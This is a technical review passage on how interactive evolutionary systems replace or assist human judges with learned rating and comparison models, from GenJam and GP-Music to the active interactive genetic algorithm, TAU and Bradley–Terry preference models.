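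Baluja and colleagues suggested giving the network a small set of measured features instead of raw pixels, and later researchers did so. Norton and colleagues' program, DARCI, reduces each picture to 102 numbers describing its colour, light, texture and shapes. It uses these numbers to determine whether an adjective such as "gloomy" fits the picture. DARCI creates a separate network for each adjective, but only once that adjective has at least 15 positive examples. At the time of their paper, DARCI had 211 networks, with an average of about 33 positive examples each.

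Features make learning from a few dozen examples more realistic, but they limit what the model can learn. If none of the 102 numbers reflects what a person likes about a picture, more ratings won't help. DARCI also partly avoids the problem of individual taste, since it collects descriptions from many website visitors. People probably agree more about whether a picture is gloomy than about whether they like it.

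Norton and colleagues' DARCI changes an existing picture by applying image filters. Half of the fitness comes from the trained networks, and the other half falls if the result is too similar to the original or too different from it. This stops the search from making a picture gloomy by turning it into something unrecognisable, but the researchers had to decide in advance how much change was acceptable.

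### The GenJam network

Researchers have an even stronger reason to replace the listener in music, because people can look over 20 pictures in a few seconds but have to hear 20 melodies one at a time. Biles (1999) calls this the fitness bottleneck in *Life with GenJam*. His jazz improviser, GenJam, keeps one population of 64 measures (single bars of melody) and another of 48 phrases, each made of four measures. Each time the listener presses the key for good or bad, the program raises or lowers the scores of the current measure and phrase by one point.

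Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, trained a network on musical material that listeners had scored. They used cascade correlation, which starts with the inputs connected directly to the output and adds intermediate units one by one, training each to correct some of the remaining error. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how large the network should be. Biles and colleagues reported that the approach failed.

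According to *Evolutionary music* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2020), Biles concluded that people hear music in complex and subtle ways that a statistical model such as a neural network does not capture well. That explanation would apply to almost any attempt to predict musical taste. The way GenJam stores and scores its music suggests some more specific difficulties.

A GenJam measure contains positions in a scale rather than fixed notes. The chord being played determines the scale, so the same measure sounds different over different chords. Its effect also depends on the measures around it. One of Biles's example phrases has a score of 25, although its four measures have scores of 7, 26, −9 and 18. These scores may be consistent, because the measure with −9 may have sounded wrong elsewhere and right in that phrase. A model whose input is a single measure, without its context, can't learn how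 context changes the measure's effect.

The scores also depend on how people use the keys. Biles watched visitors train GenJam at a technology fair and found that some tapped on every beat, some once per measure, and some once every several measures. With four beats to a measure, a listener who taps on every beat gives a good measure four points each time it plays, while one who taps once per measure gives it one. Measures that play more often also have more chances to collect points. Because people need time to react, GenJam credits a keystroke in the first half of a measure to the measure before. Listeners who react unusually quickly or slowly will score the wrong music some of the time.

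This matters little for breeding, because GenJam uses only the order of the scores. It draws four candidates at random and breeds from the two with the highest scores. Biles notes that selection works whether two scores differ by one point or by 30, provided that the difference is in the right direction. Listeners with very different tapping habits still tended to report that the music improved from one generation to the next. The size of the scores does matter for a network that has to reproduce them. If the network learns from several listeners, the scores it learns from also partly measure how often each listener pressed a key.

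Murray and Ventura (2012), in *Algorithmically Flexible Style Composition Through Multi-Objective Fitness Functions*, note that Biles later moved away from interactive evolution altogether. Murray and Ventura wrote their fitness function by hand, so it needed neither a listener nor a trained network. It measures properties such as how many notes belong to a certain key and how far the melody leaps, and the designer sets a target and a weight for each. This can produce melodies in recognisably different styles, but someone must turn musical taste into numbers, which interactive evolution was meant to avoid.

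*Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) describes a later attempt by other researchers to solve the same problem with a better network. Their program was based on GenJam and used a recurrent network to rate melodies. A recurrent network processes a melody in order and keeps a running record of earlier notes, so it can in principle rate a note by its context. The researchers compared the network with human listeners in training sessions and concluded that it could do the listener's job but still had many shortcomings.

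### GP-Music and the first large searches

In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) gave their rating model a simpler task and then used it for much larger searches. Their system evolves short tunes with genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search in which each genotype is a small computer program. Each tune's program is a tree whose leaves are notes, rests or chords, and whose branches are operations such as playing two fragments one after the other, repeating a fragment or reversing it.

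In Johanson and Poli's interactive sessions, a person rated 20 tunes in each of 10 generations, which was enough to produce pleasant results. They then trained a neural network, called an auto-rater, on one user's ratings and let it replace the user in searches of up to 500 tunes over 50 generations. The best tunes from these searches were also pleasant, but generally not as nice as those from the interactive sessions.

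The interactive session used 200 ratings by a person, while the largest automatic search needed 25,000 predicted ratings, 125 times as many. At an assumed 15 seconds per tune, a listener would need 50 minutes for the 200 ratings and more than 100 hours for the 25,000. The network eliminated this listening time from the automatic search, but the tunes got worse.

Arnold explains the network's design in seminar slides also titled *GP-Music*. The network receives one number for each note or rest, so a longer tune has more inputs. Each unit in the next layer processes a short run of notes. If runs are four notes long and each starts two notes after the last, an eight-note tune has three overlapping runs. All the units in a layer use the same weights, so a pattern learned at the start of a tune can also be recognised at the end. Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number that the program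 has to learn from a small set of ratings. Two more layers combine the results into a score from 1 to 100.

The researchers trained the network on 100 of the user's 200 ratings and tested it on the other 100. Its predictions for the test ratings were off by 7.16 points on average, and the researchers considered this a success. The largest search made 250 predictions for each training rating.

Whether an average error of about 7 points out of 100 is small depends on how widely the user's ratings varied. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 100, a model that ignored the music and always predicted the average rating would be wrong by about 25 points, so an error of 7 would be impressive. If most of them were between 50 and 70, the same model would be wrong by only about 5 points, less than the network's error. The average error also doesn't show whether the network ranks the best tunes correctly,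 which the search depends on.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Arnold says that GP-Music copied 70 per cent of each new generation unchanged from the one before, so only six of the 20 tunes in each later generation were new. Ten generations would then contain about 74 different tunes, 20 at the start and 54 afterwards, and many of the 200 ratings would be repeats. Unless the researchers kept all copies of a tune in the same half, many of the tunes in the test were also in the network's training data.

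Even a fair test of this kind would only measure accuracy on tunes like those in the interactive session. It would not measure how well the network judged the thousands of new tunes bred by the automatic searches. Arnold reports that the results were mixed and clearly worse than with manual rating, and that longer searches were not consistently better. With a good fitness function, a longer search should do at least as well as a shorter one, but it also has more chances to find tunes that the network overrates. Loughran and O'Neill similarly report that in three trials the network could produce interesting, pleasant music but was less consistent than the human user.

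Johanson and Poli's result is therefore more encouraging than that of Biles and colleagues. It shows that 100 or 200 ratings were enough for a model to find acceptable tunes in a restricted musical form, but not that a rating model can replace a listener. The network had no way to detect tunes unlike those it was trained on, and the person couldn't correct its ratings because they no longer heard the intermediate tunes.

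### More data and larger models

Rating models perform worst at the start of a session, when the user has rated almost nothing. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006) reduced this problem by using models of earlier users. According to Quiroz and colleagues, the program compares the new user's first choices with these models and predicts with the closest match while it trains a model of the new user. This sped up the early search, especially when the new user's taste resembled an earlier user's. If the new user's taste is unusual, the earlier model could hinder the search.

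Another solution is to use ratings that a person has built up over a longer period. In a 2020 study, Jon McCormack and Andy Lomas, an artist who grows intricate forms by computer simulation, trained convolutional networks on Lomas's evaluations of his earlier images. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors across an entire picture, much as GP-Music's network did along a tune, and learn which visual features to use instead of depending on a researcher's list. The pair used the networks' predictions to suggest new forms for Lomas to explore, but he still made the final judgment.

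An archive like this suits a professional who works with the same kind of form for years. It doesn't help a witness who reconstructs a face once, or anyone whose interest changes with each project. The model also learns what the artist valued in the past, which may be a poor guide for someone trying to make something new.

Deep learning has since reduced how much a model must learn from each user. A network trained on millions of pictures already recognises textures, objects and styles, so it needs the user's ratings only to learn which of these the user likes. Some researchers now do without the user's ratings and have a general-purpose model judge the candidates against a written description, as Miyazaki and colleagues did with their soft robots. Such a model can judge whether a robot moves "solemnly" without any training on the user, but it applies a general sense of the word, which may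 differ from the user's.

### When old scores stop meaning the same thing

Users score candidates relative to the others shown with them, but a rating model usually treats all the scores as measurements on one scale. This problem affects every model trained on ratings from several generations, and more powerful networks don't remove it.

Suppose a user's true opinion of a picture could be measured from 0 to 100. The first generation contains three pictures worth 10, 20 and 30. The user compares them with one another and rates them 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. By the tenth generation the pictures have improved to 50, 60 and 70, but the user again compares them with one another and gives the same ratings.

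Every picture in the tenth generation is better than every picture in the first, so the later picture should score higher in all nine pairs. It does in only three. Another three pairs are tied, and three are reversed. For example, the worst late picture has a score of 2 and the best early one has a 4, although their true values are 50 and 30. A model trained on all six scores would learn that the features of the early pictures are as desirable as those of the late ones, and so would miss the improvement the search had made.

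Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but here the user's standard has risen steadily, so each new generation adds more scores that are too low compared with the early ones. Subtracting each generation's average score from its ratings wouldn't help either, because both averages in the example are already 3 and the scores don't reflect the difference between the generations.

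The program could discard old ratings and train only on recent ones. In a session like GP-Music's, keeping only the last two generations would leave 40 ratings out of 200. That makes the shortage of data much worse, and it also removes the ratings that show which kinds of candidate the user rejected early on. If the search drifts back towards those candidates, the model may no longer predict low ratings for them.

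Showing some old candidates again would help the program compare ratings from different generations. If the best picture from the first generation reappeared in the tenth, the user would probably give it the lowest score available, and the program could infer that the standard had risen by at least three points. But each repeat uses up one of the user's limited judgments. The interface can also hide the change in the user's standard. One version of GP-Music listed all the tunes in a generation and kept the earlier ratings of copied tunes on display. This made rating more comfortable and gave the user fixed points of comparison, but an old rating that the user simply leaves in place provides no new information about how the scale has moved.

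It is even harder when the user's taste has changed along with the standard. Quiroz and colleagues give the example of someone who picks blue designs for several generations and then begins to prefer yellow. The early scores were accurate when given, but a model that averages them with later ones may recommend a compromise the user never wanted. A model given only the scores also can't easily distinguish a new preference from a careless answer.

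When the user's standard rises, the order of the scores within a generation remains much more reliable than the scores themselves. In the example, the user compared three pictures in each generation, and all six pairwise comparisons are correct. A model can learn which candidates the user preferred and ignore the numbers, provided that it compares only candidates the user judged together.

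## Models that learn from the user's comparisons

A comparison model is a surrogate that learns which of two or more candidates the user preferred. When the user's standard has risen between generations, as with the three early and three late pictures, one comparison can determine the order of all nine early–late pairs. If the user prefers the worst late picture to the best early one, every late picture must be better than every early one.

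This inference assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Comparison models depend on this assumption to learn more from each answer, and they work poorly when it fails.

### Comparing instead of scoring

People seem to compare things directly, without first scoring each one in their heads. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this by giving paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk seven tasks, including estimating ages from photographs and distances between cities. The researchers randomly assigned the hundred people in each task either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

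Direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from numbers in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17 and 46 per cent respectively. Comparing was also faster in every task. Giving one answer per pair instead of two may explain part of the time saved, but that would only halve the work, and the median time for the distance task fell from 305 seconds to 84.

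The gains were smaller in the two tasks most like interactive evolution, which were judging advertising taglines and judging how well pictures matched a search. Neither task had correct answers, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed with one another. Disagreement fell only from 31 to 29 per cent for taglines and from 27 to 22 per cent for pictures. Some of the remaining disagreement was probably due to real differences in taste, which no change to the question would remove.

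A comparison also carries less information than a score. It has only two possible outcomes, while a 100-point scale has a hundred, and it doesn't show how strongly the user prefers one candidate or whether they like either. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that, for the same number of answers, comparisons give better estimates only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They recommend first trying both methods on a few questions with known answers, which is rarely possible when the answers are a matter of taste.

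In *A Study on Application of Fitness Inference Method to PC-IGA*, Watanabe, Yoshikawa and Furuhashi (2007) had nine people with normal hearing adjust a hearing aid through an interactive search while listening through a filter that imitated hearing loss. In one version, participants rated 20 sounds on a five-level scale and then checked the ratings in sorted order. In the other, they chose between two sounds at a time in a knockout tournament. All nine found each generation less of a burden with the tournament, and eight preferred it overall. But they found similar sounds hard to compare and saw no point in choosing between two that were clearly bad. Some also thought it unfair that a bad sound could advance because it had been compared only with other bad ones.

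### The active interactive genetic algorithm

In *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005) turned a record of wins and losses in the user's comparisons into a fitness function that a computer can optimise. The search needs this function to judge candidates that the user has never seen, which it can't do from the record alone. Three of them describe the method, which they call the active interactive genetic algorithm, in a later patent, *Methods and systems for interactive computing* (Goldberg, Sastry and Llora, 2011).

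The program begins with random candidates, whose number must be a power of two, and the user judges them in a knockout tournament. Suppose the candidates are the four-bit strings A (1101), B (0100), C (0110) and D (0000), and the user prefers strings with more ones. A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final.

The program stores these answers as a directed graph, in which each point is a candidate and each arrow runs from a winner to the candidate it beat. If the user calls a match a draw, the program gives each candidate the other's wins and losses.

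For each candidate, the program then follows the arrows forwards and counts the others it reaches, which are the ones that candidate dominates. The user never compared A with D, but preferred A to C and C to D, so A dominates D too. The program also counts how many others dominate each candidate. A candidate's estimated fitness is the number it dominates minus the number that dominate it.

| Candidate | Dominates | Dominated by | Estimated fitness | Rank value |
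|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1101) | B, C, D | none | 3 | 4 |
| C (0110) | D | A | 0 | 3 |
| B (0100) | none | A | −1 | 2 |
| D (0000) | none | A, C | −2 | 1 |

Sorting by estimated fitness gives a complete ranking, shown in the last column with 4 as the best. The ranking orders all six pairs of candidates, although the user made only three choices. Four of the pairs follow from those choices, and the other two, C above B and B above D, are guesses based on the counts. Larger tournaments require more guesses. With eight candidates, seven choices settle only 12 of the 28 pairs.

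The program then fits a formula to the ranking so that it can score new strings. Llorà and colleagues used support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and favours the formula with the smallest weights among those that fit. The simplest such formula is a base value plus a weight for each bit that is a one.

With a tolerance of zero, we can work out the example by hand. D has no ones and a value of 1, so the base value is 1. B has only the second bit and a value of 2, so that bit is worth 1. C adds the third bit and has a value of 3, so the third bit is also worth 1. A has the first, second and fourth bits and a value of 4, so the weights of the first and fourth bits must add up to 2, and the smallest such weights are 1 each. The predicted value of any string is therefore one plus its number of ones. The string 1111, which the user has never seen, has a predicted value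 of 5, higher than any string in the tournament.

The program now searches for strings with high predicted values, using a compact genetic algorithm. This algorithm replaces the population with a list of probabilities, one for each bit, that the bit is a one. Each probability starts at 0.5. The algorithm draws two strings according to these probabilities and uses the fitted formula to pick the better one. Wherever the two strings differ, it moves the probability a small step towards the winner's bit. If 1011 beats 0010 and the step is 0.1, the probabilities for the first and fourth bits rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The algorithm can repeat this thousands of times without asking the user.

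Finally, the program draws new candidates from these probabilities and mixes them with an equal number of old ones in another tournament. If the string 1111 beats A, it also ranks above B, C and D. Because the tournament compares old candidates with new ones, the graph also connects the generations, which separate sets of ratings don't do. The program then fits a new formula to the larger graph and repeats the cycle.

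The draw can make the ranking wrong even when the user answers every comparison truthfully. Suppose A had met C in the first round and B had met D. A and B would reach the final, and A would win. The counts would then put B above C, although the user never compared them and would have preferred C. Fitting the formula to this ranking gives the third bit a weight of −1, so the program ranks 1101 above 1111. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that the induced ranking contains some spurious relations, and later tournaments have to correct them.

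### Two requirements on a surrogate

Goldberg and colleagues set two requirements for a fitness function of this kind. Extrapolation means the function can rank candidates outside the range the user has judged. Order maintenance means it keeps candidates in the order the user gave them.

Models that average the scores of neighbouring candidates can't predict a score above the best so far, and they can also rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose a string's true fitness is the number of ones in it, and the user has judged strings with 40, 42 and 45 ones. If a new string has 41 ones and these three are its neighbours, the model estimates its fitness as (40 + 42 + 45) ÷ 3, or about 42.3. The new string then ranks above the one with 42 ones, even though it is worse.

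A straight line avoids both problems here. It doesn't have to be accurate, because tournament selection uses only the order of the predictions, and any line that slopes upwards gives the right order. If the formula predicted 140, 142 and 145 instead of 40, 42 and 45, every prediction would be wrong by 100, but the search would choose the same parents.

To find how many judged candidates such a model needs, Goldberg and colleagues trained it on random OneMax strings in 1,000 simulated runs for each setting. A perfect ordering required two more candidates than the number of bits in the string, or 34 for 32-bit strings. This result assumes that the training examples are correctly ordered, which a knockout tournament doesn't guarantee.

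The model also assumes that each bit contributes independently. If the user likes wide stripes only on dark pictures, no fixed weight for stripe width can be right, and the model needs extra terms for combinations of features. Thirty-two bits form 496 pairs, so even a model that adds only pairs has 496 more weights to learn from the same user.

A model can satisfy order maintenance and still extrapolate badly. If the user prefers a brightness of 0.3 to 0.2, and 0.4 to 0.3, a rising line fits these choices perfectly. It also predicts that the user will like a brightness of 1 best, although that may be glaring. Only showing the user a much brighter picture can reveal the error.

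### Cycles in the preference graph

If a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the arrows in the preference graph form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three answers. A program can detect such contradictions by looking for cycles, without showing the same pair twice. Goldberg and colleagues use cycles to calculate a consistency score, which is 1 when the graph has none and falls as more candidates belong to one. They suggest that a program could also treat a cycle as a sign of fatigue and warn the user.

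The program has to break the cycle before it can rank the candidates and continue the search. By default it deletes the oldest answer in the cycle. This makes sense if the user's taste has changed, because the newer answers then reflect it better. If the user is tired, though, the newest answer may be the careless one. The patent also allows the program to ask the user which answer to keep.

A user can produce a cycle by applying the same rule to every comparison, without being careless or changing their mind. Suppose the rule is to choose the face that is better on at least two of three features. From best to worst, the eyes rank A, B, C, the noses B, C, A, and the mouths C, A, B. The user then chooses A over B for its eyes and mouth, B over C for its eyes and nose, and C over A for its nose and mouth.

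A user's answers can be inconsistent even if the comparisons contain no cycle. In a knockout among new candidates, each loser is eliminated at once, so the comparisons can't form a cycle whatever the user answers. Contradictions become visible only when candidates return to face new opponents.

Goldberg and colleagues looked for cycles in an experiment where users tuned a text-to-speech program by choosing between versions of four Catalan phrases. With an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm, users contradicted themselves an average of 2.83 times per run, typically starting around the fourteenth choice. Only one of 15 runs ended without a cycle, and that user was an expert. Fourteen choices is a short session, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may not yet have decided what they were listening for, or the versions may have sounded too similar.

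With the active algorithm, 13 of the 15 runs ended without a cycle, and users made about half as many choices. *Efficient interactive weight tuning for TTS synthesis*, a 2006 paper on the same application, also reports more natural speech than earlier tuning methods produced. But users who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, and the researchers ended the active runs when draws and cycles started to increase, usually around the third generation, which also kept contradictions down. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more consistent the active method made each choice.

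### One user and eighty runs

Goldberg and colleagues also tested how many judgments the active algorithm saves. They recruited one person with no experience of evolutionary methods and didn't tell them that the underlying problem was OneMax. The user completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths, from 4 to 32 bits.

The active algorithm needed between three and seven times fewer evaluations than a simple interactive genetic algorithm. The researchers tested the active algorithm with a human user but calculated from theory how many evaluations the simple one would need.

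The saving varied partly because the number of candidates in a knockout tournament must be a power of two. Strings of 20 bits need at least 20 candidates, which the program rounds up to 32, the same number it uses for strings of 32 bits. The first tournament therefore takes 31 choices for either length. In theory, the number of rounds stays constant as the strings get longer, so the total number of choices grows roughly in proportion to their length, though the rounding makes it grow in steps.

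OneMax also suited this method, because the regression formula and the compact genetic algorithm both treat the bits as independent. The result shows that a person's choices can train a useful model when the form of the model matches the preference. The study had one participant, so it can't show how much the saving would vary between people, and the researchers didn't measure whether the participant was less tired.

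### Predicting only some of the winners

A more cautious approach is to use the surrogate to decide some matches and leave the rest to the user, which Watanabe and colleagues call fitness inference. Their program records which round each candidate reached and uses these records to predict how good new candidates are. It can then choose the winner of a match without playing either sound.

They tested this on the hearing-aid problem with a simulated user, 16 candidates and 100 trials. Without predictions, the search reached a fitness of 0.81 after 150 choices (ten generations of 15 matches). When the model decided all the first-round matches, the search needed 30 per cent fewer choices to reach the same fitness, even though 21 per cent of the model's decisions were wrong. When it decided the second round as well, its error rate rose to 28 per cent and the search didn't reach 0.81 within 30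 generations. The researchers suggest that so many predictions left the program with too few new answers to update its records.

The best results came from using the model only when its predicted scores for two candidates differed by more than one standard deviation. The user always decided the final. The model's error rate fell to 12.9 per cent, and the user made about 90 choices instead of 150, a reduction of 40 per cent.

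A real user might not save 40 per cent of the effort, because the model takes over the easiest matches. The user's remaining matches are mostly between similar candidates, which the nine listeners had said were hard to compare. Two clearly bad candidates would also have similar predicted scores, so the program would still ask the user to choose between them. Watanabe and colleagues left testing with people for later work.

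### TAU: comparing pairs or predicting scores

In the active algorithm, the program converts the user's choices into a ranking before training a model. *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) tested whether that conversion helps or hurts. Its system, The Approximate User (TAU), shows a grid of designs, and the user selects the ones they like. Each selected design counts as better than each unselected one, so choosing three designs from a grid of 15 gives 36 preferences. TAU adds these to a graph and infers further preferences by transitivity.

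One version of TAU trains a comparison model on the graph. The model takes measurements of two designs and predicts which one the user would prefer. Another version trains a score model, which predicts a score for a single design from its measurements. To get scores to train on, this version sorts the designs into layers and gives each layer a score. The top layer contains the designs that no other design has beaten, the second contains those that are unbeaten once the top layer is removed, and so on. Both versions use a group of three small neural networks.

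The user answers the same kind of question in both versions, so the experiment compares two ways of learning from choices. It doesn't compare choices with ratings. Designs in the same layer get equal scores even if the user never compared them, and the distance between layers is arbitrary. The score model also has fewer training examples. After one screen with three selections, it has 15 scored designs, while the comparison model has 36 preferences.

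Hornby and Bongard tested TAU with a simulated user who wanted to draw a square from four connected lines. The hidden score was the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measured how nearly the ends met, how equal the sides were and how close the angles were to right angles. The simulated user selected the best design on the screen and up to two others that scored within 10 per cent of it. If no new design improved on the previous best, the simulated user asked for different ones, and after repeated failures it went back a step.

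They ran 250 trials of each version with a three-by-five grid of designs. The table gives the share of trials that reached a given percentage of the highest possible score and the average number of selection rounds this took.

| Percentage of optimal | No model | Score model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72.8% of trials, 46.5 rounds | 80.8%, 35.6 rounds | 96.8%, 19.3 rounds |
| 95 | 44.0%, 62.7 rounds | 70.4%, 42.8 rounds | 96.4%, 23.0 rounds |
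| 99 | 2.8%, 68.6 rounds | 45.6%, 46.3 rounds | 83.6%, 24.9 rounds |
| 100 | 0.8%, 74.0 rounds | 32.8%, 41.6 rounds | 75.6%, 22.4 rounds |

The comparison model was clearly the most reliable, and its advantage grew as the target became stricter. On the easier task of drawing an equilateral triangle, the choice of model mattered less. The score model reached 99 per cent of optimal in 99.6 per cent of trials, after an average of 13.2 rounds, and the comparison model did so in every trial, after an average of 9.4.

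Between rounds, TAU searched with the model alone, breeding a population of 75 designs, five times the size of the grid, for 25 generations. The model therefore made about 1,875 evaluations for each round of selections by the user, or 125 for every design on the screen. GP-Music's largest search had the same ratio, but its user couldn't correct the network during the search. TAU's user saw the results after each 25-generation search, and their next selections were used to build a new model.

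Even so, the comparison model averaged 24.9 rounds to reach 99 per cent of optimal on the square, which is above Takagi's usual maximum of 10 or 20 generations. With 15 designs per screen, the user would look at about 370 designs. The true number is higher still, because the averages seem to leave out failed trials. The average for reaching 100 per cent is lower than for 99 per cent, which would be impossible if both covered the same trials. A user who would accept 90 per cent of optimal could expect to finish in about 19 rounds, just within Takagi's maximum.

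The task also suited the models. Two of the hidden score's three parts are based on the relative lengths of the lines and the angles between them, and the models' measurements included both. The simulated user never preferred a worse design to a better one, so the experiment doesn't show how well either model works with contradictory answers.

Researchers also use comparison models in searches without a user when each true evaluation is slow or expensive. *A RankNet-Inspired Surrogate-Assisted Hybrid Metaheuristic for Expensive Coverage Optimization* (2025) argues that predicting which of two solutions is better is more robust than predicting exact values when small changes to a solution can cause sudden jumps in quality.

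### Preferences as probabilities

A preference graph treats every answer as certain until it finds a contradiction. But people choose less predictably when two candidates are close, and a statistical model can make use of this. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each candidate a hidden quality, *q*, and calculates the probability that the user will choose A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(q_B − q_A))

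Here e is about 2.718. If the qualities are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's quality is 2 and B's is 1, the user will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if the difference is 3, about 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the two qualities, so adding ten to every quality doesn't change it.

The program finds the quality values that make the user's choices most probable. If the user picks A over B three times out of four, the best estimate of the difference in quality is about 1.1. If they also pick B over C three times out of four, the estimated difference between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that they would choose A over C nine times out of ten, even if they have never compared the two.

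The model thus recovers some of the information about strength of preference that a single comparison leaves out, but it does so from the user's inconsistency. If the user picks A all four times, the most probable difference in quality is infinite, because a larger difference always fits a perfect record better. Programs therefore need to limit the qualities. They also can't learn much about strength of preference from a search in which the user sees each pair once, unless they combine choices about many similar candidates. A program can do this by calculating each candidate's quality from its features, which also lets it score new candidates. Researchers widely use the same formula to train language models on human preferences.

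Bradley–Terry can handle a cycle without deleting any answers. If the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, it rates all three as equally good. That is reasonable if the user was guessing, but wrong if the user prefers whichever face is better on at least two of three features, because they would make the same three choices every time and no set of quality scores can reproduce those choices. Cycles also occur when language models act as judges. *Taming the Judge* (2025) found conflict rates averaging 4.9 per cent across models and reaching 6.7 per cent, and *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* removes cycles by combining the preference graphs of several judges.

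The accuracy of the qualities also depends on which pairs the user compares. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) examines several patterns of comparison, including one with many comparisons inside each of two groups but only one pair linking them. For a fixed number of answers, the worst-case squared error in this pattern grows at least with the cube of the number of candidates, whereas it grows with the square if the user compares all the pairs equally often. If the user never made mistakes, a single link between two generations of pictures would settle all nine early–late pairs, but a fallible user could reverse all nine with one wrong answer. Mixing several old candidates with the new ones, as the active algorithm does, makes the ranking less dependent on any one answer.

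## Choosing which candidates the person still judges

A surrogate can reduce the number of judgments the user makes, but the model learns only from those judgments and needs new ones to correct its mistakes. Every program with a surrogate therefore needs a rule for which candidates the user should judge, and when. In Watanabe and colleagues' best hearing-aid simulation, the model decided a match between two sounds only if their predicted scores were far enough apart, and the user decided the rest.

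### Switching from the user to the model

The simplest rule is to switch once, so that the user judges the early generations and the model scores the rest. *Adaptive Evaluation Strategy Based on Surrogate Model* (Guo, Gong and Wang, 2007) makes the switch gradual. At first the user judges every candidate, then the user and the model share each generation, and finally the model scores everything. The program enlarges the population in this last phase, since nobody has to look at the candidates.

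The model's share depends on its accuracy and on the user's fatigue. The program doesn't ask users how tired they are. It calculates a fatigue score between 0 and 1, which rises with the number of generations, the time the user spends on each one, the proportion of candidates the user judges and the similarity of the candidates. The model starts judging when its predictions are close enough to the user's scores, or when fatigue reaches a set threshold. Its share of each generation is then:

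share = e^(−error × (threshold − fatigue))

The error is the typical difference between the model's scores and the user's, as a fraction of the highest possible score. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the user's fatigue is 0.3 and the error is 0.2. The model's share of the candidates is then e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, so it scores seven out of eight. With an error of 0.5, it would score six. Once fatigue reaches the threshold, the exponent is zero and the model scores all eight, however large its error.

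Tiredness is a good reason to ask the user fewer questions, but it isn't evidence that the model is right. Suppose a fresh user picks the wrong candidate in 10 per cent of comparisons, a tired user in 25 per cent and the model in 35 per cent. The tired user is still the better judge. The program could suggest a break, or stop and show the user the best few candidates so far. If it hands every judgment to the model instead, the model's errors at that point become permanent, because the program stops updating the model in the last phase. Stopping the updates is reasonable, since a tired user's scores may no longer reflect what they want. But the fatigue score is only a guess, and it may rise when the user isn't tired, because candidates become more similar as a search converges.

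In a later test of the method, thirty people tried to evolve a pink summer dress from 4,096 possible designs. They judged an average of 55 dresses each when the model's share of the judging varied, compared with 88 when the model did all the judging after the switch and 104 when it did half. The model also started earlier with the variable share, in about the eighth generation instead of the eleventh, which probably explains much of the difference.

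When the user and the model split the rating of a generation, the program has to choose which candidates the model rates. If it chooses at random, it may give the model dresses unlike any the user has rated, and the model's predictions are most likely to be wrong for those. In a test with four people per method, users rated an average of 112 dresses with random choice and between 76 and 92 when the model rated the dresses most similar to those already rated. The groups were tiny, but the result makes sense because choosing by similarity leaves the unfamiliar dresses to the user.

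### Asking about uncertain candidates

Distance from the rated candidates is a rough guide to where a model will be wrong. Sun, Gong and colleagues (2013), in *A New Surrogate-Assisted Interactive Genetic Algorithm With Weighted Semisupervised Learning*, also took the user's uncertainty into account. Their users rate a candidate with an interval, such as 60 to 80, instead of a single score, and a wider interval indicates more doubt.

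Because the user rates only a few candidates, the program also learns from unrated ones, which is called semi-supervised learning. It trains two models, and each one's predictions for unrated candidates can serve as extra training examples for the other. The program takes the width of the intervals into account when training the models and when deciding how much weight to give each model. The extra examples require no effort from the user, but they contain no new information about the user's taste. If both models rate long sleeves too highly, each will give the other more training examples with the same error.

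The program therefore asks the user to judge two kinds of candidate again: those with the best scores and those with the most uncertain scores. Checking the best candidates exposes any that the models overrate before the search breeds from them. Checking the uncertain ones improves the models where they have little data. Sun and colleagues tested the method on two artificial problems and on fashion design, and report that it reduced fatigue and was more likely to find acceptable solutions to complex design problems.

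But a wide interval can also mean that the user has no clear opinion, in which case asking again won't help. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) explain in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* how a program can distinguish a user's indifference from its own lack of data. Suppose a model predicts that the user is equally likely to choose either of two blue pictures, and equally likely to choose either of two yellow ones. The user has compared many similar blue pictures and chosen each kind about half the time, so the prediction for the blue pair is well founded. The user has never seen anything like the yellow pictures, so the true chance of choosing the left one could just as easily be 10 per cent as 90.

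If *p* is the predicted chance, the variance of the answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for both pairs. A program that picks the pair with the least predictable answer can't tell them apart, and may keep asking the user to choose between blue pictures they like equally. The variance of *p* itself is close to zero for the blue pair and 0.16 for the yellow pair. González and colleagues recommend using the variance of *p* for exploration, because it falls as the user gives more answers, even if they like both pictures equally.

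### Asking where models disagree

A program can also look for gaps in its data by training several models on the same answers and finding a question on which they disagree. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, developed an algorithm that infers a hidden system's structure from as few experiments as possible. It evolves two populations, one of possible models of the system and one of tests that would reveal something new about it. Schmidt and Lipson (2006), in *Actively probing and modeling users in interactive coevolution*, applied the idea to users, so the hidden system was a person's taste and each test was a pair of candidates.

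As Hornby and Bongard describe it, the program evolves a population of neural networks that predict the user's choices, then picks the next pair of candidates to show. The most useful pair is one on which networks that fit all the earlier answers make opposite predictions. Whichever candidate the user chooses, some of those networks must be wrong, and the program can replace them with better ones before it picks another pair.

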